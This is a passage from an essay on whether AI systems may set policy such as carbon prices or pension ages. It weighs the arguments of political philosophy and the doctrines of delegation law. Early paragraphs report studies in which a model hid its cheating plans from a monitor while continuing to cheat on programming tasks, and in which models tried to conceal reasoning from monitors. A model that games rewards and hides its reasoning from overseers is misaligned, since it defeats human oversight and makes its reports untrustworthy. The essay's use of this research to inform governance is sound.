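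The difference is harmless for addition, because anyone can check the sum, but it matters more for a carbon price. Suppose a system's published reason for a higher price is rising emissions, but the price actually rose because the supplier had changed a setting. The published reason might be good enough to justify the higher price, but it would hide who had caused it and be a poor guide to what the system will do next quarter.

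Reasoning that a model writes before it decides is probably better evidence than an explanation it writes afterwards, at least on hard problems. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor when a task was too difficult to do without writing out their steps. Setting a carbon price may well be that difficult. But training can make this evidence unreliable. Also in 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for writing down its plans to cheat on programming tasks, and it learned to leave the plans out while continuing to cheat. A government that rewarded its supplier for explanations the public liked would similarly risk getting more appealing explanations for the same decisions.

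Looking inside the model is not yet an adequate substitute. According to Rost, current methods work on full-sized commercial models but identify individual features without explaining whole decisions. Rost also expects the problem to get worse as systems improve. If a system's reasoning were far beyond human understanding, citizens could not use even a perfectly faithful account of it, and Rost thinks better institutions alone could not solve this.

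Parliament can avoid depending on a model's account of itself by asking it to propose a rule for calculating the carbon price, rather than asking it for a new price every quarter. Parliament could then debate the rule and enact it. The rule might raise the price by 3 per cent for every 1 per cent by which emissions exceed the planned path. Anyone with a calculator could check each price, and critics could attack the rule without knowing why the model proposed it, though they should still ask who would profit from it.

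A simple rule is somewhat less accurate than a neural network because it can't respond to as many factors. At the dam, the lost accuracy could do serious harm in an unusual storm, and people have less need to follow the reservoir system's reasoning because they can check its record. A simple rule for the pension age would lose almost no accuracy. Denmark and Finland already link their pension ages to life expectancy by law, and once a parliament has done this, there is no decision left for an AI system to make.

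## Freedom and equality under automated rule

Even a country that sets its pension age by formula needs someone to apply the law. Suppose the law lets people retire three years early if their work has ruined their health. When a bricklayer with a bad back applies, an official has to decide whether his back is bad enough. She may be fair and kind, but whether he can retire early depends on her judgment, so he has a reason to be polite to her.

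Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that replacing such officials with software could make citizens freer and more equal. They accept that automated systems may be biased or opaque, and may obscure who is responsible, but they think human discretion has serious faults of its own. Their argument runs:

1. To dominate people is to be an agent with uncontrolled power to interfere in their choices.
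2. Officials who use discretion have some of this power over citizens, even in a democracy.
3. Software has no will of its own and no rank in society.
4. Therefore, replacing officials' discretion with software reduces domination and social hierarchy.

### Kind masters and polite claimants

The idea of domination comes from ancient Rome, where a slave with a kind master was still a slave. The philosopher Philip Pettit bases his theory of freedom on it. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) gives the modern example of an employer who could fire a worker for talking about politics but lets her talk freely at election time. Nobody interferes with her, but on Pettit's view she isn't free, because she speaks only by permission. He holds that people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

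As long as people apply the law, officials will always have some discretion. Pettit accepts this discretion provided that citizens can contest decisions and have abuses punished, have good reason to trust the officials, and have equal influence over the laws, and that the laws rest on reasons everyone could accept. Someone who loses under these conditions is unlucky but isn't dominated by anyone.

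Sparks and Jayaram disagree. They give the example of police who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion". That standard is so vague that courts often defer to the officer, so people on the street still depend on the officer's will, even if voters adopted the standard fairly and courts hear complaints. They add that Pettit's conditions, especially trust, are hard to meet in practice.

How much freedom automation adds depends on whether all official discretion is a form of domination. If it is, software would free a bricklayer even from a well-supervised official. If Pettit is right that it is not, a bricklayer who can appeal to an independent tribunal may already be free, and software would add little.

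The argument about equality draws on the philosopher Niko Kolodny. *The Pecking Order* (Kolodny 2023) traces many political ideas, including the case for democracy, to people's objection to standing below others. According to Kolodny's *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?*, a person stands below someone who has more power over her, more ability to give orders that people obey, or more of society's respect. The relation must be lasting and between human beings. Kolodny thinks it makes no sense to rank a person above or below a force of nature or a company such as Procter & Gamble.

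In one of Kolodny's examples, a boss has equally good business reasons to fire a worker and to keep him, so he may do either. But the boss wrongs the worker if he threatens to fire him unless he washes the boss's car. Software in the pensions office has no private interests to serve, and the bricklayer gains nothing by flattering it.

*Democracy and Social Equality* argues that unequal power is not itself a kind of social inequality and that the two are at best contingently related. If that is right, taking power from officials might not change people's social standing.

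### Whose will the software carries out

Software that decides pension claims follows somebody's instructions. If the treasury tells the supplier to refuse more claims, a bricklayer who claims a pension is subject to the treasury's will, and the software only carries it out.

Sparks and Jayaram reply that this is still an improvement, because whoever writes the rule decides about everyone in advance rather than about him in particular. They quote the political theorist Frank Lovett, who argues that even an oppressed group is better off under public rules, since its members know where they stand and needn't curry favour. They also think software can avoid imposing its designers' private will if the people's representatives introduce it, citizens can challenge its decisions, and it considers only factors that everyone could accept. A bank's lending software would meet none of these conditions.

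Lovett's point depends on the rule being public and staying the same. If the supplier retrains the model every month, the bricklayer can no longer predict how it will treat his claim. Automation also concentrates power, since one biased setting affects every claimant. But the engineer who chose the setting has never met the bricklayer and can't demand a favour from him.

Müller (2023), in *Political Equality and Algorithmic Rule*, accepts that software can make rule more predictable and less discriminatory, but argues that the people who deploy it keep their power over everyone else and only limit how they use that power. Automation could therefore stop front-line officials from abusing their power over the public while leaving the hierarchy above those officials intact.

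The right to challenge decisions is then especially important. Sparks and Jayaram admit that an appeal to a human brings back discretion, and suggest that this may be a reason to automate appeals as well. But if the rule itself is faulty, a second program that applies it will refuse the bricklayer again. It is worth accepting some discretion to have a human tribunal, because its members can notice that the rule is absurd and say so publicly.

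### Rules that keep people down

Removing the official's will would achieve less if people can be dominated without any particular dominator. In *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, Gädeke (2020) imagines a man with a gun in a park. In a society that punishes mugging whoever the victim is, he is dangerous, but she argues that he doesn't dominate anyone. In a sexist society that tolerates the mugging of women, he dominates the women he has noticed but not the men, because the law would protect the men. Even with no mugger in the park, women in that society lack the standing that men have, which Gädeke calls systemic domination.

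Sparks and Jayaram take Gädeke to mean that domination needs no agent, and concede that republicans who agree with her have no special reason to favour automation. Her position is closer to Pettit's than this reading suggests, since she holds that systemic domination comes from the many people who sustain sexist norms. In *Replies*, Kolodny suggests that Gädeke's account is not about domination at all.

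The problem can arise in a pension system. Suppose a full pension requires 40 years of contributions, and a woman who spent ten years caring for her children and parents gets three quarters of it. Software would apply this rule to every carer in her position, without malice but also without the exceptions a sympathetic official might have made.

Sparks and Jayaram can answer that software never acts in bad faith, and that designers can restrict it to acceptable factors more reliably than a ministry can restrict its staff. This would protect carers from a prejudiced official, but not from the 40-year rule, which parliament would have to change.

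### Nobody to resent

Sparks and Jayaram suspect that anyone would feel uneasy about a machine sending them to prison, even if the length of the sentence were exactly right. They try to explain this unease with the idea that rulers and ruled should be able to change places.

Aristotle thought that citizens of a democracy should rule and be ruled in turn. A legislator who raises the pension age has a reason to be careful, because she will reach that age herself one day. Software has no such reason, because it does not retire. But human rulers are often not subject to their own decisions either, and few judges, for example, ever stand trial.

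The legal scholars Brennan-Marquez and Henderson require only that the person judging and the person judged could have been in each other's place, as a juror could have been the defendant. Both can then see the verdict as their community's decision rather than one person's will. Sparks and Jayaram doubt that this is enough. If a society chose children at random to become rulers for life, anyone could have been a ruler, but few would call it a democracy.

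They suggest instead that citizens need to be able to judge the people who judge them. An official who refuses the bricklayer's claim may have to face his resentment, which may make her think again. In a caste system, by contrast, the lower castes are not supposed to blame the upper ones. The bricklayer can criticise a program, but resenting it is pointless, and its designers are far away and can say they never foresaw his case.

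Sparks and Jayaram aren't sure how much this matters. They imagine a marriage in which the partners share every decision equally but never blame each other, and they think it lacks something essential, though they admit that society isn't like a marriage.

When parliament raises the pension age, voters express blame mainly through elections. They can punish a minister at the polls whether or not she feels their resentment, so they need a named person who answers for the decision.

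### Software with goals of its own

Resenting software would make sense if it had something like a will. Sparks and Jayaram mention this possibility in a footnote and set it aside as remote. It is less remote now that AI agents pursue goals over many steps, though it is unclear whether pursuing a goal amounts to having a will.

If software had a will, people could sensibly blame it, but it might also be an agent that could dominate them. Pettit's definition of domination doesn't require the dominator to be human. A collective agent can dominate if it can interfere at will and is aware of its power. A pension system that pursued solvency, kept track of its own powers and could refuse claims as it chose might fit that definition.

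On Kolodny's account of hierarchy, by contrast, only human beings can be anyone's superiors, so an AI agent could make the bricklayer less free without making him its inferior. According to Pettit, Kolodny grants that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable, but considers inferiority to another person the more obvious wrong.

*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applies Pettit's theory to an AI far more intelligent than people. Even if the AI always acted in people's interests, they would be like the pets of a kind owner, because only its goodwill would restrain it. Consulting them wouldn't be enough, since a free people must be able to stop a government whose reasons don't convince them.

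Luck (2024) replies in *Freedom, AI and God* that, by the same reasoning, people shouldn't want a perfectly good God to exist. Luck also points out that Pettit once wondered whether only "god-like" or "machine-like" creatures could sustain a republic without domination.

Nobody could vote such a God out of office, but a parliament can keep control of an AI pension system. If ministers can overrule and replace the system, they control its power, as they do a civil servant's. Sparrow's argument would apply only if that control failed, for example because the supplier refused to cooperate.

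### From pension claims to the pension age

Danaher (2020) argues in *Freedom in an Age of Algocracy* that rule by algorithm can both free and enslave people, so each use needs its own assessment. For example, deciding a pension claim and setting the pension age need separate assessments.

Sparks and Jayaram defend automation only for administering, enforcing and adjudicating the law, and most of their argument doesn't apply to making it. The bricklayer depends on an official who decides about him personally. A pension age of 68 applies to his whole generation, and a legislator can't lower it for him as a favour. He and his fellow voters also have some control over legislators because they can vote them out. Sparks and Jayaram rely on that control when they argue that software can serve a public purpose, since they want the people's representatives to introduce it. Replacing those representatives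 with software would remove one of the conditions that were supposed to make the software acceptable.

The argument from equality applies better to AI. Sparks and Jayaram report Kolodny's view that people can have equal influence over a decision when none of them has any, as in a lottery for military service. Kolodny also sees an advantage in inheriting laws from the dead, who can't be anyone's social superiors. If an AI system set the pension age, a bricklayer and a banker would have equal say because neither would have any.

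In practice, somebody would still choose the system, write its goal and be able to switch it off, so Müller's objection applies here too. But suppose nobody had those powers. No citizen would then rank above any other, though the people wouldn't be governing themselves, so any fault in that arrangement would have to be something other than inequality.

### A computer that knows what people want

*Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* (Slater, 2025) describes the philosopher Alexander Guerrero's proposal to replace elected legislatures with bodies chosen by lot, each responsible for one subject, such as farming or tax. Each body would have about 300 members serving three-year terms, with a hundred leaving every year. They would hear from experts and then pass laws. Rich interests would have less reason to court them than to court politicians, because each member would have a small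 share of power over one subject for a short time. Guerrero expects the laws to follow public opinion more closely and to be better in themselves. Lachlan Umbers objects that rich interests could still influence the experts.

Slater grants Guerrero's predictions to show what would follow from them. He imagines an AI named Landru, after a computer that governs a society in *Star Trek*. Landru studies surveys and social media, and people generally agree that its policies are far better than the politicians' own. Politicians begin to copy its proposals. Eventually one of them ignores its advice, with bad results, and voters decide in a referendum to let Landru make all policy. It responds at once to changes in public opinion, gives everyone's views equal weight, and costs much less than hundreds of legislators. Slater uses the example to argue that responsiveness and good policy aren't all that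 matters, and Guerrero doesn't claim that they are. If they were, a country that could build Landru ought to use it.

In Slater's view, Landru's citizens have not authorised its decisions. He compares them to an employer whose assistant arranges meetings and orders furniture without asking. Even if the employer was about to request the same things, he can complain that the assistant didn't wait for his decision. Slater explains this by the value of autonomy, of being the author of one's own life, and extends it to whole peoples, though he acknowledges the dispute over whether a group can be an agent. If Landru set the pension age at 67, the voters would not have chosen it, even if they would have settled on the same age after a year of debate.

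Although the voters authorised Landru in the referendum, Slater argues that an occasional vote isn't enough for autonomy, which depends on how a people lives over a long period. He adds that people can't be responsible for a policy if they know nothing about it or the reasons for it. He would accept policies drafted by an AI if the public regularly decided on them and could learn why the AI preferred them, although he doesn't specify how often people should vote or in how much detail.

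### Obeying a decision and making it one's own

The political philosopher Cristina Lafont explains why a vote to trust a decision-maker may not be enough. Her book *Democracy without Shortcuts* criticises schemes that bypass public debate and expect citizens to defer blindly to whoever decides. *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (Lafont, 2020) explains that deference can be blind in several ways. A voter may know nothing about the issue, or have no reason for choosing one decision-maker over another. Lafont is mainly concerned with what she calls politically blind deference, in which voters have no reason to expect decisions that fit their own interests, values and aims. Someone who chooses a candidate by tossing a coin defers in this way, as does someone who obeys an expert only because the expert is likely to be right.

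Lafont thinks citizens can't make a decision their own just because it is likely to be correct, since they must also fit it with their other beliefs. "You may blindly obey decisions but you cannot blindly make them your own," she writes. Suppose an AI system sets the pension age at 70, and a citizen accepts this because the system is usually right. She doesn't know whether the reason is that healthy people ought to work, that the young already pay too much, or that the fund would otherwise run dry. Each reason has different implications for disability benefits and taxes, so she can't tell what else she should now support.

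She also doesn't think the right to withdraw consent makes blind deference democratic. In her view, citizens who authorise a dictator to make every political decision don't live in a democracy, even if they can later revoke that authority. Her standard is stricter than the one applied to a sleeping sovereign, who remains in charge as long as he can wake.

Lafont bases the standard on coercion. A pension law, for example, forces people to pay contributions and to wait for their money. Those who pass it owe its opponents reasons that address their actual concerns, even if the majority thinks those concerns are mistaken. Legislators can't ignore their fellow citizens' objections the way scientists can ignore a theory that has long been disproved.

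### Trusting a party and trusting a machine

The obvious reply is that citizens already defer to others about almost everything. *The Possibility of Democratic Participation* notes that they often know little about politics and seem to decide on weak grounds. Goodin (2020), in *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*, objects that no real country could get everyone to endorse every law, and that people can reasonably rely on others' judgment in many ways without deferring blindly. If a voter may leave the decision about the pension age to a party whose manifesto he hasn't read, perhaps he may leave it to an AI system too.

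Lafont agrees that delegation is acceptable and doesn't require everyone to endorse every law. A voter who knows nothing about pension finance can still choose a party because it generally sides with manual workers. He may be wrong about the party, but he has a reason to expect decisions he could support, and the party will need his vote again.

Governments choose experts for their knowledge, not their values. In *A militant defence of democracy*, Lafont (2020) accepts that experts may make important decisions, such as setting interest rates, if citizens have first settled the goals and priorities through public debate.

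An AI system told to choose a "fair and affordable" pension age would lack a party's mandate, because nobody would have elected it for its values, and an expert's mandate, because citizens wouldn't have settled the priorities it was meant to serve. A system that applied a formula parliament had debated and passed would have an expert's mandate, and the bricklayer could rely on it without understanding the arithmetic.

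Landru is harder to exclude, because it follows public opinion. Goodin describes a citizen who accepts majority rule because, under certain conditions, it is the rule most likely to give her what she wants. Lafont agrees that this citizen isn't deferring blindly. Someone who trusts Landru because it usually reaches the decisions she would have reached herself seems to be in the same position.

Lafont has a better objection to Landru, which concerns the people who disagree with its decisions. Suppose it raises the pension age to 70 because most people want lower contributions. A 25-year-old who disagrees can try to change her neighbours' minds, and Landru will register any change in their views. But no legislator has to answer her, and her neighbours have little reason to listen, since nobody is asking for their votes. Under an elected parliament, she could question the party that supported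 the change, join its opponents and campaign to reverse it.

Even advice can encourage blind deference. Lafont imagines passive voters following the recommendation of a body chosen by lot. A proposal then wins 80 per cent of the vote instead of 65, and its opponents look much more isolated than they are. A government that sent every household an AI system's preferred pension age before a referendum would risk the same result. It could instead publish the system's estimates of what each age would cost and who would pay, and leave recommendations to political parties, which have to defend them.

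## Decisions that may not be handed over

Slater and Lafont object to rule by an AI even if it decides well. Courts also reserve some decisions for particular people, usually without asking who would decide best. John Locke gave the classic reason in 1690, when he argued that the people lend a legislature its power "only to make Laws, and not to make Legislators". Applied literally, this principle would abolish most regulators, so courts have had to settle how much of a decision a legislature must make itself.

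### How much a legislature must decide

The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has let Congress leave choices to an agency if the law gives the agency an "intelligible principle", meaning a general policy to pursue and limits to stay within. The Court expects more guidance when an agency's decisions affect the whole economy than when they settle a narrow technical point.

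The Court has struck down only two statutes under this rule, both in 1935. One let the President ban certain shipments of oil but gave him no criteria. The other let him approve codes of "fair competition" for entire industries, with almost no standards to guide him. But the Court has upheld statutes that told agencies to act in the "public interest" or to set "just and reasonable" rates. A Harvard Law Review commentary, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), calls the rule "remarkably lax".

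The commentary is about *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a U.S. Supreme Court case over a fund that subsidises phone and internet services for poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries. Every quarter, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) divides the fund's expected costs by the phone companies' expected revenue, and each company pays that share of its revenue. In early 2022 the share was 25.2 per cent. Consumers' Research, a non-profit, argued that this was a tax and that Congress should have capped it.

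The Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three. Congress had told the FCC to collect a "sufficient" amount, and Justice Elena Kagan read that word as both a minimum and a maximum. She wrote that someone who asks a friend to order sufficient food for five people is not asking for 500 pizzas. Congress had also specified who should benefit and which services qualified. Kagan doubted that a numerical cap would add anything, since a law that let the FCC collect any amount up to $5 trillion would give it no guidance.

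The American rule protects Congress's responsibility for basic policy and the ability of courts and the public to check whether an agency has followed Congress's instructions.

The Court also approved the role of a private company. The company projects the fund's costs, and the FCC reviews its figures, publishes the resulting rate and has 14 days to make further changes. If the FCC does nothing in that time, the rate counts as approved. An AI system whose decisions took effect unless vetoed would work in much the same way. The lower court had suspected that the company had the final say in practice, but the Supreme Court found it enough that the FCC could overrule the company.

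American judges are stricter about whether Congress has granted a power at all. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs because a power to "regulate" imports did not include a power to tax them. Justice Neil Gorsuch warned that a ruling for the President could have let a later president impose tariffs on petrol-driven cars to reduce emissions, according to E&E News' *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs*. Dreeben (2026), in *Constitutional Duels in the Court's Rejection of Trump's Tariffs*, notes that the justices agree that Congress should lead in some areas but not on which ones. An American agency would therefore be unwise to base a carbon-pricing system on a vague old statute. A new statute with an emissions target would probably satisfy the intelligible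 principle requirement. The agency's independence from the president might still be an obstacle, since Justice Brett Kavanaugh has reservations about giving such powers to independent agencies, according to SCOTUSblog's description of his separate opinion in the FCC case.

Under the German courts' essential-matters doctrine, parliament itself must decide whatever is essential to people's basic rights. In 1978 the Federal Constitutional Court held that only parliament could decide whether the country should use nuclear power. But it allowed parliament to require that reactors meet the current "state of science and technology", and to leave officials to determine what that was.

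In 2021 the same court applied the doctrine to a climate law that left the government to set yearly emissions limits after 2030. It ruled that parliament must set the limits itself or give more detailed criteria for them. Parliament's approval of limits drawn up by the government was not enough, because it would not involve the public debate that lawmaking does. The doctrine protects that debate as well as basic rights, so approving an AI's draft without much discussion could conflict with it.

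German law also restricts who may decide. Engel explains that officials who exercise public power must be appointed, directly or indirectly, by a government that parliament chose. The state can make exceptions for private bodies but must justify each one, for instance by the body's superior expertise. Since 2017 the general law on administrative procedure has allowed fully automated individual decisions only if a legal rule permits them and they involve neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. This protects a citizen's claim to have a person weigh her case when it requires judgment. A separate law on social benefits is looser and allows full automation unless something about the case calls for an official.

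The European Union's rule on delegation comes from a 1958 case about scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steel company, objected to charges calculated by private bodies in Brussels to which the European Coal and Steel Community had delegated the task. The Community's court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers, but not discretion so wide that the delegate makes economic policy. Such wide discretion replaces the institution's choices with the delegate's and transfers responsibility to the delegate. The Meroni doctrine protects the balance of power that the treaties set up between the European institutions.

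The EU's Court of Justice loosened the doctrine in 2014. Britain had challenged a law that let the European Securities and Markets Authority ban short selling (betting that share prices will fall) in an emergency. The authority had to use its own judgement to decide whether markets were in danger, but the court upheld the law because it set conditions for a ban and courts could review whether the authority had met them.

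In 2018 France's Constitutional Council reviewed a law that let officials base an individual decision on an algorithm alone. The Council accepted this because officials would define the algorithm's rules in advance and so keep their power to make them. Officials must also be able to explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm treated her case. The Council concluded that they may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without their control and approval. This limit protects the citizen's right to an explanation and the principle that public authorities make the rules. It still allows machine learning, since an official can approve each new version.

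The French limit and the German law on automation apply to individual decisions, so they wouldn't affect the three bills. The other rules probably would, although no court has yet ruled on an AI system that makes policy:

| | Reservoir releases | Carbon price | Pension age |
|---|---|---|---|
| American intelligible principle | Allowed | Allowed, because the law sets a target | Probably allowed: "fair and affordable" is no vaguer than "public interest" |
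| German essential-matters doctrine | Allowed if the statute fixes the water levels | Allowed if parliament sets the emissions limits and the main criteria for the price | Not allowed unless the statute contains the age or a rule for finding it |
| EU Meroni doctrine since 2014 | Allowed | Allowed for adjustments within set conditions, but not for a free choice of price | Not allowed: choosing the age is economic policy |

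### Whether an exact goal is enough

In *Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) argue that machine learning can easily satisfy American law. They imagine a workplace safety regulator that writes several possible rules and tests them in a simulation. The program learns how profit-seeking employers would respond to each rule, then picks the rule that best meets a goal the regulator has set. The regulator could put that rule into force automatically.

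Their main argument is that such a program needs an objective function, a mathematical statement of what it should maximise. If courts accept "the public interest" as an intelligible principle, they should also accept a goal precise enough for a computer.

Coglianese and Lehr also consider the Supreme Court's hostility to private lawmakers, as in 1936, when it struck down a law that let some coal producers make rules for their competitors. They think judges would treat software differently because it has no business interests and officials can reject its choice or switch it off. They compare it to a measuring instrument, such as a thermometer, which nobody thinks food regulators delegate power to when they use it. An appeals court let the FCC use a private company's audience figures in its rules on who may own radio stations.

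The main argument is open to the objection that an exact goal may not be Congress's goal. Suppose Congress tells an agency to price carbon "in the public interest", and an engineer at the agency turns this into an exact formula that Congress didn't choose. Coglianese and Lehr expect that a Congress that knowingly authorised such a system would also give it clear goals, but that is a guess about legislators, and using the software doesn't make it true. Kagan's example of the $5 trillion cap supports the objection because it shows that a law can be exact and still leave the important choice to someone else.

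A thermometer is also a poor comparison for an AI system that sets policy. If two thermometers in the same freezer give different readings, at least one is faulty, but two carbon-pricing systems could both work perfectly and still produce different prices because their designers gave different weight to drivers' costs. The system resembles an instrument only after someone has made such value judgments. Coglianese and Lehr accept that people must make the value judgments in a rule, and that officials may be unable to supervise a very fast system until after it has acted.

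They also assume that software pursues only the goal its users give it. This was a fair description of the algorithms they had in mind in 2017, but it is less true of language models, which acquire attitudes in training. Engel and his colleagues gave four leading models three dilemmas about sacrificing one life to save five. All four were more willing than people to divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five. Only Claude was very reluctant to save five people by pushing someone off a bridge or by sacrificing a patient who would otherwise have survived. The companies don't disclose these attitudes, so a ministry may unknowingly choose a moral outlook when it chooses a supplier.

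Coglianese and Lehr are probably still right about how American courts would rule. But nearly any delegation can satisfy a rule that allows "the public interest" as guidance, so satisfying it is weak evidence that a delegation is proper.

### Acting in the public's name

Some philosophers think the law fails to address a deeper problem, which is who decides rather than how much discretion they have. *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) argues that the difficulties with automated public decisions would remain even if engineers eliminated bias and opacity.

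The political philosopher Chiara Cordelli developed one version of this idea in *The Privatized State* (2020), about governments that hire companies to run prisons and welfare offices. Following Kant, she holds that private people may not impose their own judgment on others, even if it is correct. Officials may do so because they decide in everyone's name, with the people's authority and within a shared system of public rules. A contractor who decides whether a claimant has tried hard enough to find work changes that claimant's rights without this standing, which Cordelli thinks neither a valid contract nor good results can provide.

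In *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), Dorfman and Harel apply a similar argument to software, claiming that an AI system's decision can't count as a public decision, meaning one made in the public's name. *Can AI-Based Decisions be Genuinely Public?* (2024) makes the same claim about punishment, parole and welfare payments. Dorfman and Harel's earlier work on privatisation helps to explain this claim. They argued that an agent acting in someone's name must defer to that person's view of what to do, and that officials can do this because they work in an institution where politicians continually guide and correct them.

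A supporter of automation could answer that software defers better than any official, because it follows every instruction and has no ambitions. Dorfman and Harel could reply that following a setting isn't deferring, any more than a door defers to the person who pushes it. But the public seems untroubled by machines that give orders. Engel mentions traffic lights, which long ago replaced police officers at junctions. A red light is an order to stop, and drivers don't regard it as any less public because no officer gave it.

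The natural explanation is that the order to stop at a red light comes from the traffic authority, which decided how the lights should work. Software can carry out a public decision people have already made, much as Rousseau thought a people could transmit power but not will. The traffic authority leaves a red light nothing to decide, but a parliament that asks for a "fair and affordable" pension age leaves an AI system to decide almost everything, and it is hard to see how the result would be parliament's decision. On this reading, the arguments of Cordelli and of Dorfman and Harel count against software that makes public choices but not software that applies them.

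### The non-delegable core

In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) try to list the decisions that a state may never delegate to an algorithm. Their "non-delegable core" contains any decision that determines fundamental rights, uses coercive power, has irreversible consequences, or requires moral judgment that nobody can fully specify in advance. A human must take part in making these decisions, and checking the results afterwards is not enough.

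In the 1970s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. A wiser computer would meet that objection, but Engin and colleagues make one that doesn't depend on how well machines decide. They distinguish between being answerable and being accountable. Auditors can make a system answerable by inspecting its records, but only a person or an institution can be accountable, because someone has to bear the blame and face dismissal. Having a second AI system review the first adds a step to the process, but it doesn't provide anyone who can be held responsible.

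They also expect good performance to make the problem worse, because people feel less confident about overruling a system that does well, until the person who is supposed to decide only signs off on its decisions. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, officials gradually removed human checks on automated debt notices even though the system performed badly. Hundreds of thousands of the debts turned out to be unlawful, and it took a royal commission to establish who was accountable.

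That experience is a strong argument for naming a responsible person in advance, but a weaker one for having a person take part in every decision. A minister answers to parliament for thousands of decisions that her clerks make without her, and she could answer for a program's decisions in the same way. Engin and colleagues reply that people who write the rules can't be responsible for a decision in circumstances they never foresaw. This is a good reply when cases vary widely, as those involving families do, but not when they are much alike, as with parking permit applications.

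The items on the list also need narrowing. Coercion is far too broad a category, because it includes every tax and traffic light. Many governments raise tax thresholds and benefits automatically in line with inflation, and it would be odd to require an official to consider each increase.

Whether a decision affects a fundamental right is a better test of whether it may be handed over, but mostly when the decision is to refuse someone that right. If a program registers a citizen to vote as soon as she turns 18, it determines a fundamental right, but she has no reason to object. If it removes her from the register, she should be able to put her case to a person before she loses her vote. A rule that required human involvement in both cases would delay everyone who was entitled to register.

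The reservoir is a hard case for the rule about irreversible consequences. Suppose a dam upstream fails, and the system must open the gates within three minutes, flooding some farms, to keep the water from reaching the town. Drowned livestock can't be brought back, so under the rule this decision may not be handed over. But waiting for an engineer could kill people, which is also irreversible. Parliament would do better to decide beforehand which land floods first and let the system act. Setting a pension age, by contrast, is reversible, because a later parliament can always lower it, yet it is a far more political decision than opening a gate.

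Conflicts of values, which Engin and colleagues cover under moral judgment, best explain these examples. They are why the pension age belongs with elected representatives, and why the town would accept an automatic gate once parliament had settled whose land comes first. This suggests that the list should apply to the decision that settles the conflict, not to every decision that follows from it.

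Some decisions have all four features. A court that takes a child from her parents uses force, limits a basic right, does harm that may be irreversible, and must judge a family that no rule describes exactly. Even if a program predicted abuse more accurately than judges do, the parents could reasonably insist on a person who listens to them and has to answer for the result. The program's prediction could still be part of the evidence. Among policy decisions, going to war is the clearest equivalent.

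Engin and colleagues add that many small decisions can together amount to one that nobody may delegate. Their example is content moderation, where no single deleted post matters much but millions of deletions can narrow public debate. For such cases they require an institution that watches the overall pattern and can correct it. The reservoir needs such an institution too, because ten years of hourly releases, none of them a political act, might have favoured the farms over the town in every dry summer.

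### How ends get into the means

Tucker's rule against delegating big distributional choices, the German doctrine and the non-delegable core all depend on separating ends from means. Under all three, the people's representatives should choose the ends but may delegate the choice of means. In practice, technical settings often contain hidden choices about ends.

The discount rate is the best-known example. It determines how much a future cost counts today. Harm *H* that happens in *t* years has a present value of

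*H* / (1 + *r*)^*t*

where *r* is the discount rate. Suppose that today's emissions will do 1 trillion worth of harm in a century, and that preventing it would cost 100 billion now. At a rate of 1 per cent, the harm counts as about 370 billion, so prevention is a bargain. At 3 per cent it counts as 52 billion, and prevention costs nearly twice what it is worth. At 5 per cent it counts as only 8 billion. If the law tells an AI system to weigh the costs of cutting emissions against the benefits and lets it pick the rate, the system has made the policy.

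A legislated target limits this problem but doesn't remove it. If the target is a total amount of emissions over 25 years, the carbon price should rise each year by the discount rate to meet it at the lowest total cost. If the price rose more slowly, the country could save money by postponing some cuts, and if it rose faster, by making some sooner. The table uses the simplifying assumption that the price must reach 200 a tonne in the final year.

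| Discount rate | Present value of 1 trillion of harm in 100 years | Carbon price in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 370 billion | 156 |
| 3% | 52 billion | 96 |
| 5% | 8 billion | 59 |

In reality the final price would also vary, but a higher rate would still leave more of the burden to later drivers, even though parliament has fixed the target.

An advocate of delegation might hope that a clever enough system could discover the correct rate. Economists often calculate it as

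*r* = ρ + η*g*

Here *g* is the expected growth of consumption, η measures how much less an extra pound matters to people as they get richer, and ρ is how much less people's welfare counts merely because they live later. In his 2006 review for the British government, Nicholas Stern used 0.1 per cent for ρ, 1 for η and 1.3 per cent for *g*, which gives a discount rate of 1.4 per cent. William Nordhaus preferred values of about 1.5 per cent for ρ, 2 for η and 2 per cent for *g*, which give 5.5 per cent. AI might improve the forecast of growth, but ρ is a judgement about how much people alive now ought to care about those who come later.

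Nordhaus's defenders answer that the discount rate should reflect the returns people demand on their savings, which an AI system can measure. This position is respectable, but adopting it is also a value judgment. Savings show how people trade their own present against their own future, and they leave out the preferences of the people who will be alive in 2120.

Officials already make policy through technical choices. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency raised its estimate of the harm caused by a tonne of carbon dioxide from $51 to $190, partly by lowering the discount rate it applies to future harm from 3 per cent to 2. Congress didn't vote on the change. An AI system could make such choices harder to notice.

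Similar choices arise without any discounting. Suppose the reservoir system must minimise the monetary value of flood damage, and can send the water towards either ten houses worth a million each or thirty worth 200,000 each. The damage would be 10 million in the first case and 6 million in the second, so the system floods thirty families to spare ten. If the statute instead measured damage by the number of homes flooded, which is an equally technical measure, the system would flood the ten.

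Since 2018 Britain has ranked many patients for liver transplants with a formula that estimates how much longer each would live with a new liver. The formula counted only the next five years, a limit that the people who chose it probably saw as a statistical convenience. A 30-year-old who might gain forty years got no credit for most of them, and critics later complained that younger patients were waiting longer.

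### How many settings a parliament can choose

Parliament can choose these settings itself. It could write a discount rate of 2 per cent into the carbon-pricing statute and a definition of flood damage into the reservoir statute. Legislatures routinely make such choices. A tax law may contain hundreds of rates, thresholds and exemptions.

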